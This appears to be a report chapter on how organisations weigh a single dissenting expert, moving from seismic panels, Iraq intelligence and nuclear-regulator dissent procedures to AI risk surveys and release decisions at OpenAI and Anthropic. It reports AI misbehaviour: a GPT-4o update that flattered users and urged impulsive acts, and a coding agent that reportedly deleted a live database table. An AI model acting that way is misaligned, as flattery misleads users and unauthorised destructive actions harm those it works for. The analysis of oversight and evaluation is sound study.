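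That target changes how much weight an outlier should get. One expert in a panel of five automatically gets 20% of the weight, but his view may be much rarer than that among seismologists generally. If only 2% of them would share it after studying the evidence, the facilitator can give it 2%. In the example, the pooled chance then falls from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 34,000, which is still three times what it would be without the outlier.

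This is more defensible than trimming because the facilitator has to hear the outlier's reasons first. But it also gives one person a lot of power, since nobody can poll the informed community, whose view may differ from current opinion. Few AI experts would put the risk of the company's model at 60% today, but many more might if they had all watched the tenth expert's trial. A facilitator who counts current opinion will give her too little weight, because most of those experts have not seen the trial, which is also why the nine votes against her mean so little.

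The guidelines set out four levels of study, so that organisers can match the effort to the question. In a level 1 study, an analyst reviews the literature, while in a level 4 study, a facilitator leads a full panel through workshops. A National Academies review panel judged that SSHAC had made substantial contributions, chiefly on eliciting and combining expert opinion. It is still unknown whether expert 5 was right, because checking an annual probability of one in thousands would take thousands of years.

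### The aluminium tubes

As in the 1976 swine flu case, the dissenters over Iraq's weapons were less alarmed than the majority. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy a huge number of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for artillery rockets. After the invasion, investigators found no nuclear programme and concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

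The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, written for a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, shows how much evidence the dissenters had. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, had already reported that Iraq used tubes with exactly the same dimensions in its rockets. It also calculated that a country making one bomb a year would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with rotors this size. Iraq was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country secretly building a bomb had ever run.

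CIA analysts became more confident when the Army's experts on conventional weapons said the tubes were poor material for rockets, which looked like independent corroboration. But the Army's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets and said they had never received the Energy Department's report. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined because it had already decided what the tubes were for. Some analysts treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and therefore as further evidence that they were for centrifuges.

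The estimate printed the dissents, but the main text said what "most agencies" believed. Each agency had an equal voice, and a senior official complained that the FBI had the same vote as Energy on a question about centrifuges. The WMD Commission warned that this wording can hide that a dissenting agency knows more than the majority. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, because of other purchases and a report about African uranium that turned out to rest on forged documents. The CIA said it would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The estimate counted the two agencies as agreeing, which hid that they had rejected or discounted each other's reasons. Only the State Department bureau dissented on both the tubes and the rebuilding.

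The Department of Energy's position shows that a dissenter who is right on one question may not be reliable on others. An Energy analyst admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission found no political pressure on analysts to change their judgements, but an agency already in the minority on one question may be unwilling to be in the minority on a second.

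The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the public version of the estimate omitted the dissents and turned several statements of opinion into statements of fact. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, officials also played down the two departments' views on the tubes in the months before the war.

In the same estimate, the agencies that had overruled several well-informed dissenters on one weapon trusted a lone false warning about another. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, relying almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed to know of mobile factories for germ weapons. He had made it up. The Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him without properly checking his credibility, and the foreign service that held him would not let American officials question him directly. The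 commission noted that a steady stream of reports can look like confirmation even when they all come from one source.

Congress responded in 2004 with a law that requires national intelligence estimates to include individual agencies' alternative views and to separate evidence from analysts' assumptions. In 2007 the director of national intelligence issued standards for all analysts that cover uncertainty, sourcing and alternative explanations. The agency that supplied a source must now also review that source's reliability before an estimate relies on it, a rule meant to prevent another case like Curveball. Carlin (2005), who had run a division of the State Department's intelligence bureau for thirteen years, was sceptical in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* that flagging disagreement would help. He observed that the idea comes up now and again but rarely seems to work.

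One reason may be that a footnote only informs the reader. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of American agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that report a dissent to leaders from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. The dispute over the tubes needed the second kind, because measurements could have settled whether the tubes were suitable for rockets. A joint committee of nuclear specialists tried several times to meet about the dispute in the weeks before the estimate, but never did.

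### How the nuclear regulator hears a dissent

The NRC has one of the most detailed procedures for resolving a dissent, which it calls a differing professional opinion. Its directive (NRC, 2023) sets out the stages of the procedure.

1. An employee or contractor who disagrees is expected to raise the matter informally with a supervisor first. If the agency's position is still a draft, a separate "non-concurrence" process applies. Once the agency has settled its position on a technical, legal or policy issue, the employee can file a differing professional opinion on a standard form.
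2. A programme manager handles the filing, and the agency's enforcement office helps assign it to a senior official, usually the director of the relevant office or region. If public safety may be in immediate danger, senior officials can act at once.
3. The official sets up a panel of employees who know the subject, in consultation with the person who filed. The panel reviews the dispute and reports its conclusions and recommendations.
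4. The official makes the decision and must explain it to the filer in writing. The 2023 goal was to finish within 135 business days. If the filer was right about something, the official assigns follow-up work with completion dates.
5. The filer can appeal to the agency's top manager, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports to them. The goal for an appeal was 77 business days.
6. The agency keeps the case file. It can release the records after a review, and it summarises the public cases in a weekly report.

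The panel assigns knowledgeable people to examine a lone dissenter's claim, which is what the tenth expert most needs. Its independence is limited, because its members are colleagues from the same agency and the official who decides can reject their advice.

The worst weakness was slowness. The two goals together came to 212 business days, or about ten months, and the agency has not always met them. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes dissents filed after an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The NRC approved the owner's requests to keep the reactor running without the generator, first for up to 21 days and then for up to 62. Even under the 2023 timetable, a panel could have taken more than twice as long to rule on the risk as the reactor spent operating without the generator.

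A better-known case took over a year. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner had dealt with new findings about nearby earthquake faults. The agency rejected his dissent in May 2014 and his appeal that September, by which time the press had published the dissent. Peck got a written answer to his argument, which Boisjoly never did, though the rejections do not show that Peck was wrong.

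In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for these cases to between 11 and 21 business days. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff assigned to a dissent will now work on nothing else until it is finished, and they will first check whether the agency has already answered the same point. A new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance to safety, so serious ones get more resources. Two trial runs of the non-concurrence process averaged 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past.

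An answer within a month is far more useful to someone worried about an imminent decision. But two trials are very little evidence, and neither tested the process for settled positions. Screeners also have to estimate how serious a problem is before anyone has investigated it. That works well for routine disputes, but badly when the dissenter argues that the agency has misjudged the seriousness.

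### Use, outcomes and retaliation

Mike King, the NRC's top manager, told Nuclear News that employees use these two processes about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. He added that many of the issues are "not all that safety significant". He has a stake in saying so, since the dissenters are disputing his agency's decisions, but his remark fits the low base rates in other fields.

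A small number of filings could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally or that they are afraid to file. The NRC has looked into this repeatedly. Its inspector general audited the programme in 2000 in the *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, and a special review panel interviewed senior managers, people who had filed and members of the panels that judged the filings. A later NRC improvement project based its recommendations on users' most common complaints. The 2023 directive bans harassment and retaliation by managers or colleagues, and the inspector general can investigate alleged reprisals. The NRC's stated reasons for revising the directive included staff surveys and a 2018 study of reprisal and the "chilling effect" on people who raise concerns.

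The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) reports that former commissioners, senior leaders and staff were still discussing how to improve the process at a workshop in June 2025. Across the government, POGO found few public cases of a dissent channel changing a policy or prompting a serious rethink. Agencies may keep some successes quiet, and a dissent can improve the reasoning behind a decision without reversing it. But with so few known successes, employees have little encouragement to risk their careers by dissenting.

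Surveys of people who filed dissents also miss everyone who decided not to. To find out whether fear stops staff from raising warnings, an agency would have to ask a random sample of them whether they have ever had a serious safety concern and what they did about it.

### Iben Browning's earthquake

Late in 1990, a single expert's warning disrupted life across several American states. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, had predicted a 50% chance of a major earthquake around 3 December in the New Madrid seismic zone. The zone, which runs through Missouri and neighbouring states, produced a series of huge earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. Browning argued that the pull of the Sun and Moon would peak that day and could set off a fault that was ready to slip.

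Seismologists at the time thought an earthquake of about magnitude 6.3 struck the zone roughly every 70 years. The chance of one striking in any given five-day period was therefore about 1 in 5,000. Browning's figure was 2,500 times higher, so he would have needed extraordinarily strong evidence to support it.

His supporters pointed to his record, above all the claim that he had predicted the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco. The director of an earthquake centre at a Missouri university said publicly that people should take the forecast seriously. Many people took this as scientific confirmation, although the director had no independent evidence. A moderate earthquake shook the region in September 1990, which also looked like confirmation.

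Most seismologists had ignored the prediction because they thought it was absurd. By October public alarm was so great that a group of them examined it for the US Geological Survey. They first checked the proposed mechanism and found that any link between tides and earthquakes was too weak to support a forecast for a particular day. Then they reviewed Browning's earlier statements. Before the 1989 earthquake he had spoken in general terms about earthquakes around the world and had not named the San Francisco area. They concluded that his record was no better than guessing.

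Households bought earthquake insurance anyway, many schools closed on 3 December, and reporters crowded into the small town of New Madrid, but no earthquake came. The scare left some people better prepared for a real earthquake, but an ordinary safety campaign could have done the same.

The scientists needed only existing tide tables, earthquake catalogues and recordings of Browning's talks to check his warning. If they had done this in the spring, schools and newspapers would have had an authoritative answer before the panic set in. Ignoring an obviously poor warning can be a serious mistake if the public doesn't understand why it is poor.

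### What case histories leave out

People study Challenger because it blew up, so the case alone can't show that organisations should always listen to worried engineers. Suppose that over the years NASA's managers had overruled 100 serious objections and one of those launches had ended in disaster. The history books would describe the one warning that proved correct, and the other 99 would be in internal files, if anyone had recorded them.

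Case histories can show, at best, what share of disasters someone had warned about. A manager facing a new objection needs to know what share of objections are followed by a disaster, which could be 1% even if someone had warned of every disaster in history. Case histories also omit warnings that managers heeded, because a postponed launch leaves no accident to investigate. The counted records from medicine and drug safety are better evidence. The NRC's case files could be too, since the agency records each dissent before anyone knows the outcome. A researcher could count how many old dissents proved right.

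Knowing the outcome also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, and they thought the facts pointing to it were more relevant. Readers of the Challenger testimony know which of Boisjoly's observations mattered, but the managers did not know this on the night they compared soot from a cold flight with soot from a warm one.

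The comparison was poor because it left out the flights with no damage, nearly all of them in warmer weather. In 1989 the statistician Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues included those flights and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. No one should launch seven people at those odds. But if the true figure was close to 13%, the launch was still likely to succeed, and if it had, Boisjoly's colleagues at Thiokol would have remembered him for nearly delaying it without good reason.

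The officials' testimony has the same flaw. A few weeks after seven people had died, several said that they would have stopped the launch had they known of the objections, and the commission believed them. The WMD Commission called hindsight "an occupational hazard" for inquiries like its own, and the evidence about the tubes was less clear-cut at the time than it looks now. Even investigators who favoured the rocket explanation found facts that fitted it badly. For example, Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for its rockets while trying to buy expensive ones abroad.

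A case history also cannot show that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights when it began to overhaul its handling of dissent, and it then flew 22 more missions without losing another. Even if the risk per flight had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

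## How AI risk studies treat outlying answers

Researchers who ask experts about AI risk have to decide what to do with an answer far from the rest, even though most of them have no launch to approve and so never have to overrule anyone. Governments and companies often read only the published summary, so an answer lost during the analysis is unlikely to reach them.

### A Delphi panel of 272 experts

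For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a total surveillance state. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

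This format lets an expert report that a risk will probably do modest harm but has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, which a single severity score would not show. Dangerous capabilities (AI systems that can, for example, deceive people or help build weapons) and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5. But the mean estimated chance of catastrophe if governments and companies add no new safeguards was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

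Those figures are averages across the raters. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel where everyone said 21.5%, or from one where a quarter said 80% and the rest said 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe.

The published confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, gives a rough idea of which is closer. It shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, so it depends on how widely the answers vary. If about 120 people rated this risk, which is the number who claimed expertise in it, the standard deviation of their answers was roughly

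$$\sqrt{120} \times \frac{26.4 - 16.9}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

No answer can be below zero, so none was more than 21.5 points below the mean. For the standard deviation to be 27, at least one expert must have answered more than 27 points above the mean, which is above 48.5%. The tenth expert's 60% might not have stood out much on this panel.

If hers had been the only high answer, however, it would barely have changed the mean. Among 120 raters, changing one answer from 1% to 60% raises the mean by about half a percentage point, compared with almost six points on the company's panel of ten. A lone warning can therefore be almost as hard to detect in a large panel's mean as in a small panel's median.

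Saeri and colleagues sensibly set no consensus threshold for severity, but they did set one for who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match it (their supplement gives this second figure as 50%). When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of items reached consensus, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most at the extremes, but part of the gap comes from the scale itself. A median of 5, the highest rating, means at least half the panel answered 5, whereas a median of 3 is possible when far fewer people answered 3.

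### Which reasons survived

Between rounds, the panellists saw histograms of everyone's answers, the other experts' anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. A dissenter could therefore explain her reasoning to the whole panel, and some panellists responded to what others had written. After reading in one summary that some experts thought AI has no goals of its own, a panellist replied at length, citing a coding agent that had reportedly deleted a table from a live database while carrying out its own plan. Another revised their scores for competition between developers after reading how it could lead companies to cut corners on safety.

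The paper prints three to five comments on each risk, including some from people whose estimates were far from the average. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failures at 40%, when the panel's mean was about 14%. The expert expected secretly developed autonomous weapons to spread beyond the conflicts they were built for.

But the first criterion for choosing a comment was that it reflected a pattern across several experts. This is a reasonable way to give readers a fair picture of the panel, but it works against comments that only one person could have written. If the tenth expert had described her trial, the other panellists would have seen it, but it would have been unlikely to be printed.

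The comments also suggest that some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. One expert counted deaths from AI-guided drones in Ukraine as harm that dangerous capabilities had already caused. Another might have considered only future systems. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different routes to catastrophe. An expert who answers 40% because they expect $100 billion in cybercrime losses could agree on all the facts with one who answers 2% because they are imagining a million deaths.

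Shorter summaries show less of the disagreement among experts. MIT's web page for the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with five takeaways. One is that 18 of the 24 risks carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but none mentions that the experts were sharply divided over those chances.

### Who left and who volunteered

Saeri and colleagues do not report whether answers converged between rounds, or whether the 58 people who left had given higher or lower ratings than those who stayed. Their data are public, so another researcher may be able to find out.

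Dropout probably did not change the headline figure much. Suppose 95 of 120 raters stayed and averaged 21.5%. The full panel's mean would have been about 18% if the 25 who left had averaged 5%, and about 25% if they had averaged 40%.

Who takes part in a study could matter far more than how it treats outlying answers. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through email invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. If the other 80% would have put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 5% on average, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 8%, not 21.5%.

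There are good reasons to suspect that the ratings are biased towards greater concern. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer a survey about them. Each expert also rated only their own specialities, where they may be especially worried. Saeri and colleagues raise both points themselves.

One result points slightly the other way. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, whereas specialists in that risk had rated its severity only 20th out of 24. The specialists apparently did not exaggerate their own subject compared with everyone else, although "concern" and "severity" are different questions. Some of the people who declined may also have been alarmed but busy. Nobody has surveyed them, so the 5% in the example is only a guess.

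Self-selection is a reason to distrust the 21.5% as an estimate of what AI experts in general believe, but only a weak reason to ignore an individual high answer, since a worried volunteer may still have noticed a real danger. This panel was not well placed to find such people, because only nine of the 227 members whose type of employer the paper lists worked for a frontier AI company, where staff can test a model before its release.

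### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, builds models that convert AI capabilities into expected damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts for one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. The questions took the form "if this is the hardest test an AI model can pass, how many criminals will attempt such attacks?" The model then combines the answers:

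$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Murray and colleagues have a computer pick one expert at random, draw a value for each part of this formula from that expert's answers, and multiply the values. The computer repeats this many times, so each expert supplies about a ninth of the results. Analysts could instead average the experts' answers to each part and multiply the averages.

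Whether a study multiplies each expert's own answers together before averaging, or averages each part first, makes a large difference when an outlier is more worried about several parts at once. Suppose eight experts think AI will leave the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success unchanged, while a ninth thinks it will triple all three, raising total damage to 27 times its current level. Keeping each expert's answers together gives a 3.9-fold average increase. Averaging each part first gives only a 1.8-fold increase, because her high estimate of one part is then mostly multiplied by the other experts' low estimates of the rest. Taking the median of each part would give no increase, so her view would have no effect on the result.

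The ransomware results look rather like this example. Damage was below the mean in at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. One or two experts may have been much more worried than the others, or most of them may have allowed for a small chance of very heavy damage. Rerunning the model with one expert left out each time would show which explanation is right.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly be because counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. An expert with outlying views can therefore affect the result much more through her estimate of the number of attackers than through her estimate of their chance of success.

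Murray and colleagues also checked whether people far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Murray and colleagues describe this as a test for people who all have the same information. It would be unfair to the tenth expert, who disagrees with everyone but has good reason to be confident about what happened in her own trial.

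Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline (the level of risk without AI), apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. In a panel of nine, each of these experts has as much influence as a dissenter with excellent evidence.

### Dangers with no place in the model

A model can miss the worst outcomes even if it keeps every expert's answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that their approach probably underestimates risks with fat tails, where a few enormous losses make up much of the total. The experts' ranges express uncertainty about an average, such as the average damage from a successful attack, so they don't show how much worse than average a single attack could be. Murray and colleagues recommend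 modelling tail risks separately.

Murray and colleagues also chose their scenarios partly from historical data. Some experts had suggested more novel dangers, such as an AI agent using a self-spreading program to attack driverless cars. The researchers judged these to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months, which was probably reasonable for so short a period. But an expert who wants to warn about such an attack has nowhere to enter it. She can either leave her concern out or misreport it as a high number for ransomware. Organisers could avoid this by asking every panellist what the model omits before asking for any numbers.

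The same project gave individual experts much more say over the baseline. One specialist reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted any correction. To test whether the review would catch errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. The test was useful, though it covered only one person. His corrections didn't need a vote because he could explain what was wrong with the numbers.

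### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI had nine models to fill in, and the ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so it tried using an AI model as the panel. Murray and colleagues described five imaginary cybersecurity experts, such as a "red team operator" who breaks into companies' systems to test their defences. They gave each description to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and asked it to answer as that person. They used only one round because a second made little difference.

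The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also varied less among themselves and expressed less uncertainty than the humans did.

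An earlier test suggests why. SaferAI compared its simulated experts with two groups of human experts, and the simulated experts closely matched only one group. They tended to doubt that solving every problem in a hacking competition showed that an AI model could carry out real attacks. Many human experts share that doubt, and it may be right, but a panel that consistently takes one side of an unresolved dispute will make it look settled.

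In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) kept more of the original method. They also used five personas, but added an AI mediator that sent round the statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower figures, and the points of disagreement. To test accuracy, they asked five AI models to predict how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, where the true rates were known. The two leading models' predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and were typically off by about five percentage points.

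That is much better than simple rules such as predicting the average, but the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, the largest errors came when an agent outperformed every other agent the panel had been told about. Someone who warns about a new AI model is often claiming that it outperforms the known ones in this way.

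When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three earlier studies of human experts, their panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. The biggest differences were on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. In SaferAI's ransomware study, one gap came from an ambiguous question, and the estimates were consistent after Lorenz and Fritz reworded it. They had to rerun the program to find that sort of misunderstanding, whereas a human panel would have had to meet again.

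None of this shows that simulated experts can produce real dissent. Five personas based on one model have the same training, and Kohli found that even nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Organisers can tell a persona to disagree, but that only makes it a devil's advocate. Personas also have no private evidence. The "red team operator" has never broken into a system and cannot report something odd it saw last week. Newer models may give better estimates, but they would still lack private evidence unless they had run tests of their own.

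Simulated panels may be more useful for examining a dissenter's evidence than for replacing her. The company could run a panel with and without the tenth expert's trial report and compare the answers. A large change would suggest that her report deserves urgent attention. If nothing changed, that would be weak evidence against her, because the simulated experts might all have failed to understand why the report mattered.

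### Large surveys and their medians

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

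News reports often give only the median of 5%, which fairly describes the middle respondent. But the mean was 14.4%, and since half the respondents answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 23.8%. People with serious worries were therefore not rare outliers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

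The wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The pooled date for a 50% chance was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second. One would expect similar answers to such similar questions, so the 69-year gap is a reason not to read too much into any one person's distance from the group. The survey was anonymous and had a single round, so nobody could ask an outlier what she had meant.

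In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks the same group of more than 300 experts about AI's progress and effects over several years. Unlike a one-off survey, this should eventually allow the institute to check whether experts who often differ from the median on short-range questions turn out to be right.

### Putting the disagreement first

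The institute has also run a study of disagreement, in which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend eight weeks discussing why they differed. Neither group had moved far by the end. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was then 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

A median for all 22 people would have fallen between the two groups and described almost nobody. Keeping the groups separate let the researchers look for the source of the disagreement, much of which seemed to be about timing. When they asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. A company would find this useful to know, because a disagreement about how soon a danger will arrive calls for different evidence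 from one about whether it exists.

This design works well for two established camps, but it would have been less suitable for the tenth expert, who belongs to no camp and whose main claim somebody could check in a week.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The writers reviewed research and did not vote on probabilities, so there were no votes to average.

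The 2025 edition describes expert disagreement in words. It reports that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of advanced AI, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more honest than a single figure would be, but a reader cannot tell whether "some" means three people or fifty, or whether those who think it likely have evidence the others lack.

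The 2024 interim edition came closer to including a minority report, with a short section for differing views. In it, an adviser from Ireland objected that the language might make humanity's prospects look bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. As with swine flu and the aluminium tubes, the lone dissent was less alarming than the main text. The objection was about tone, so it could not be tested, but readers could see who had made it and why.

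### The studies compared

None of these studies was set up to have someone check one person's observation, because they were meant to estimate broad risks, not to inform a decision about releasing a particular model. A company therefore can't rely on their methods alone to handle a warning like the tenth expert's.

| Study | Who answered | What they saw of others' views | How the organisers combined answers | What happened to extreme answers | Published reasons |
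|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, 34 to 163 per risk | Histograms, comments and AI-written summaries | Mean of probability distributions | Kept, but one person barely moves the mean | Three to five comments per risk |
| Murray and colleagues, human panel | Nine cybersecurity experts | Estimates and reasons, discussed in a workshop | Equal share for each expert | Kept, with each expert's answers held together | Yes, in an appendix |
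| Murray and colleagues, simulated panel | Five personas of one AI model | Nothing | Equal share for each persona | Less variation than among humans | Yes, in an appendix |
| Lorenz and Fritz | Five personas of one AI model at a time | Statistics and arguments from an AI mediator | Mean or median, depending on the quantity | Little influence where they used the median | Examples |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2,778 AI researchers | Nothing | Median and mean for extinction risk | Invisible in the median, visible in the mean | Mostly numbers only |
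| Rosenberg and colleagues' study | 11 worried people and 11 sceptics | The other side's arguments | Separate median for each group | Both groups' views stayed visible | Yes, for both sides |
| International AI Safety Report | Nearly 100 writers and advisers | Drafts of the report | Written summary without a vote | Described as what "some" experts think | Yes, in the text |

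## How AI developers and regulators handle a single concern

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the testers' unease had not stopped the launch.

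The new version did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and a small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers had not named it either, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Managers chose to rely on the good test and trial results over a few people's impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

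A trial that measures whether users like a model is a very poor check for flattery, because people tend to enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. Users' approval therefore seems to have helped cause the fault, and it then helped clear the model for release. A more independent test would have given the old and new versions the same bad plans and counted how often each praised them. This would probably have taken a day, but someone would first have had to ask the testers what felt wrong.

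OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would block launches over problems such as deception or personality on qualitative evidence alone, even when user trials look good. It did not specify how many testers have to object, who has to answer them, or how often testers had been uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and if testers had complained about all of them, managers would have learned very little from their complaint about this one.

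### Staff surveys on a research threshold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked its staff whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Under the policy it followed until February 2026, a model that could fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work would cross a threshold requiring the company to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In May 2025, Anthropic listed a staff survey among the tests in its system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.

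Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. According to the model's system card, five of them first answered that it could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months with better supporting tools. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic followed up with them. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the final count, nobody thought the model could do the job.

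METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, found that Anthropic had counted one of the 16 survey respondents as a no, although that person had never directly answered the key question (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR also objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly calibrated responses to such surveys are.

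Anthropic was right to check surprising answers, since people often misread questions. But it went back only to people who had said yes, which could lower the count but not raise it. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question the other way, and nobody asked them. Employees may also find it awkward to repeat an inconvenient answer when their employer queries it, however politely. Helmer's Delphi rules put the same lopsided burden on panellists outside the middle half.

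Even 16 genuine noes would have been weak evidence about the rest of the staff. If a share $q$ of all employees would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would contain no yes at all with probability $(1-q)^{16}$. This stays above 5% as long as

$$q < 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17$$

So the survey could not rule out that one employee in six disagreed, and Anthropic had not chosen its sample at random.

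The majority was probably still right, and the five early yeses look like false alarms, though the company dismissed them for poor reasons. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, because its own tests and other later evidence indicated that the model could not do research in key fields. But it thought the survey and the rest of Anthropic's case were not enough to show this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz similarly judged that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down".

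Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not staff thought the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a disputed judgement, because the safety work no longer has to wait for people to agree.

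### METR's disagreement over the speed of research

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

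METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible as arithmetic, but most readers would have concluded that the company was confident of being below the threshold when it was not.

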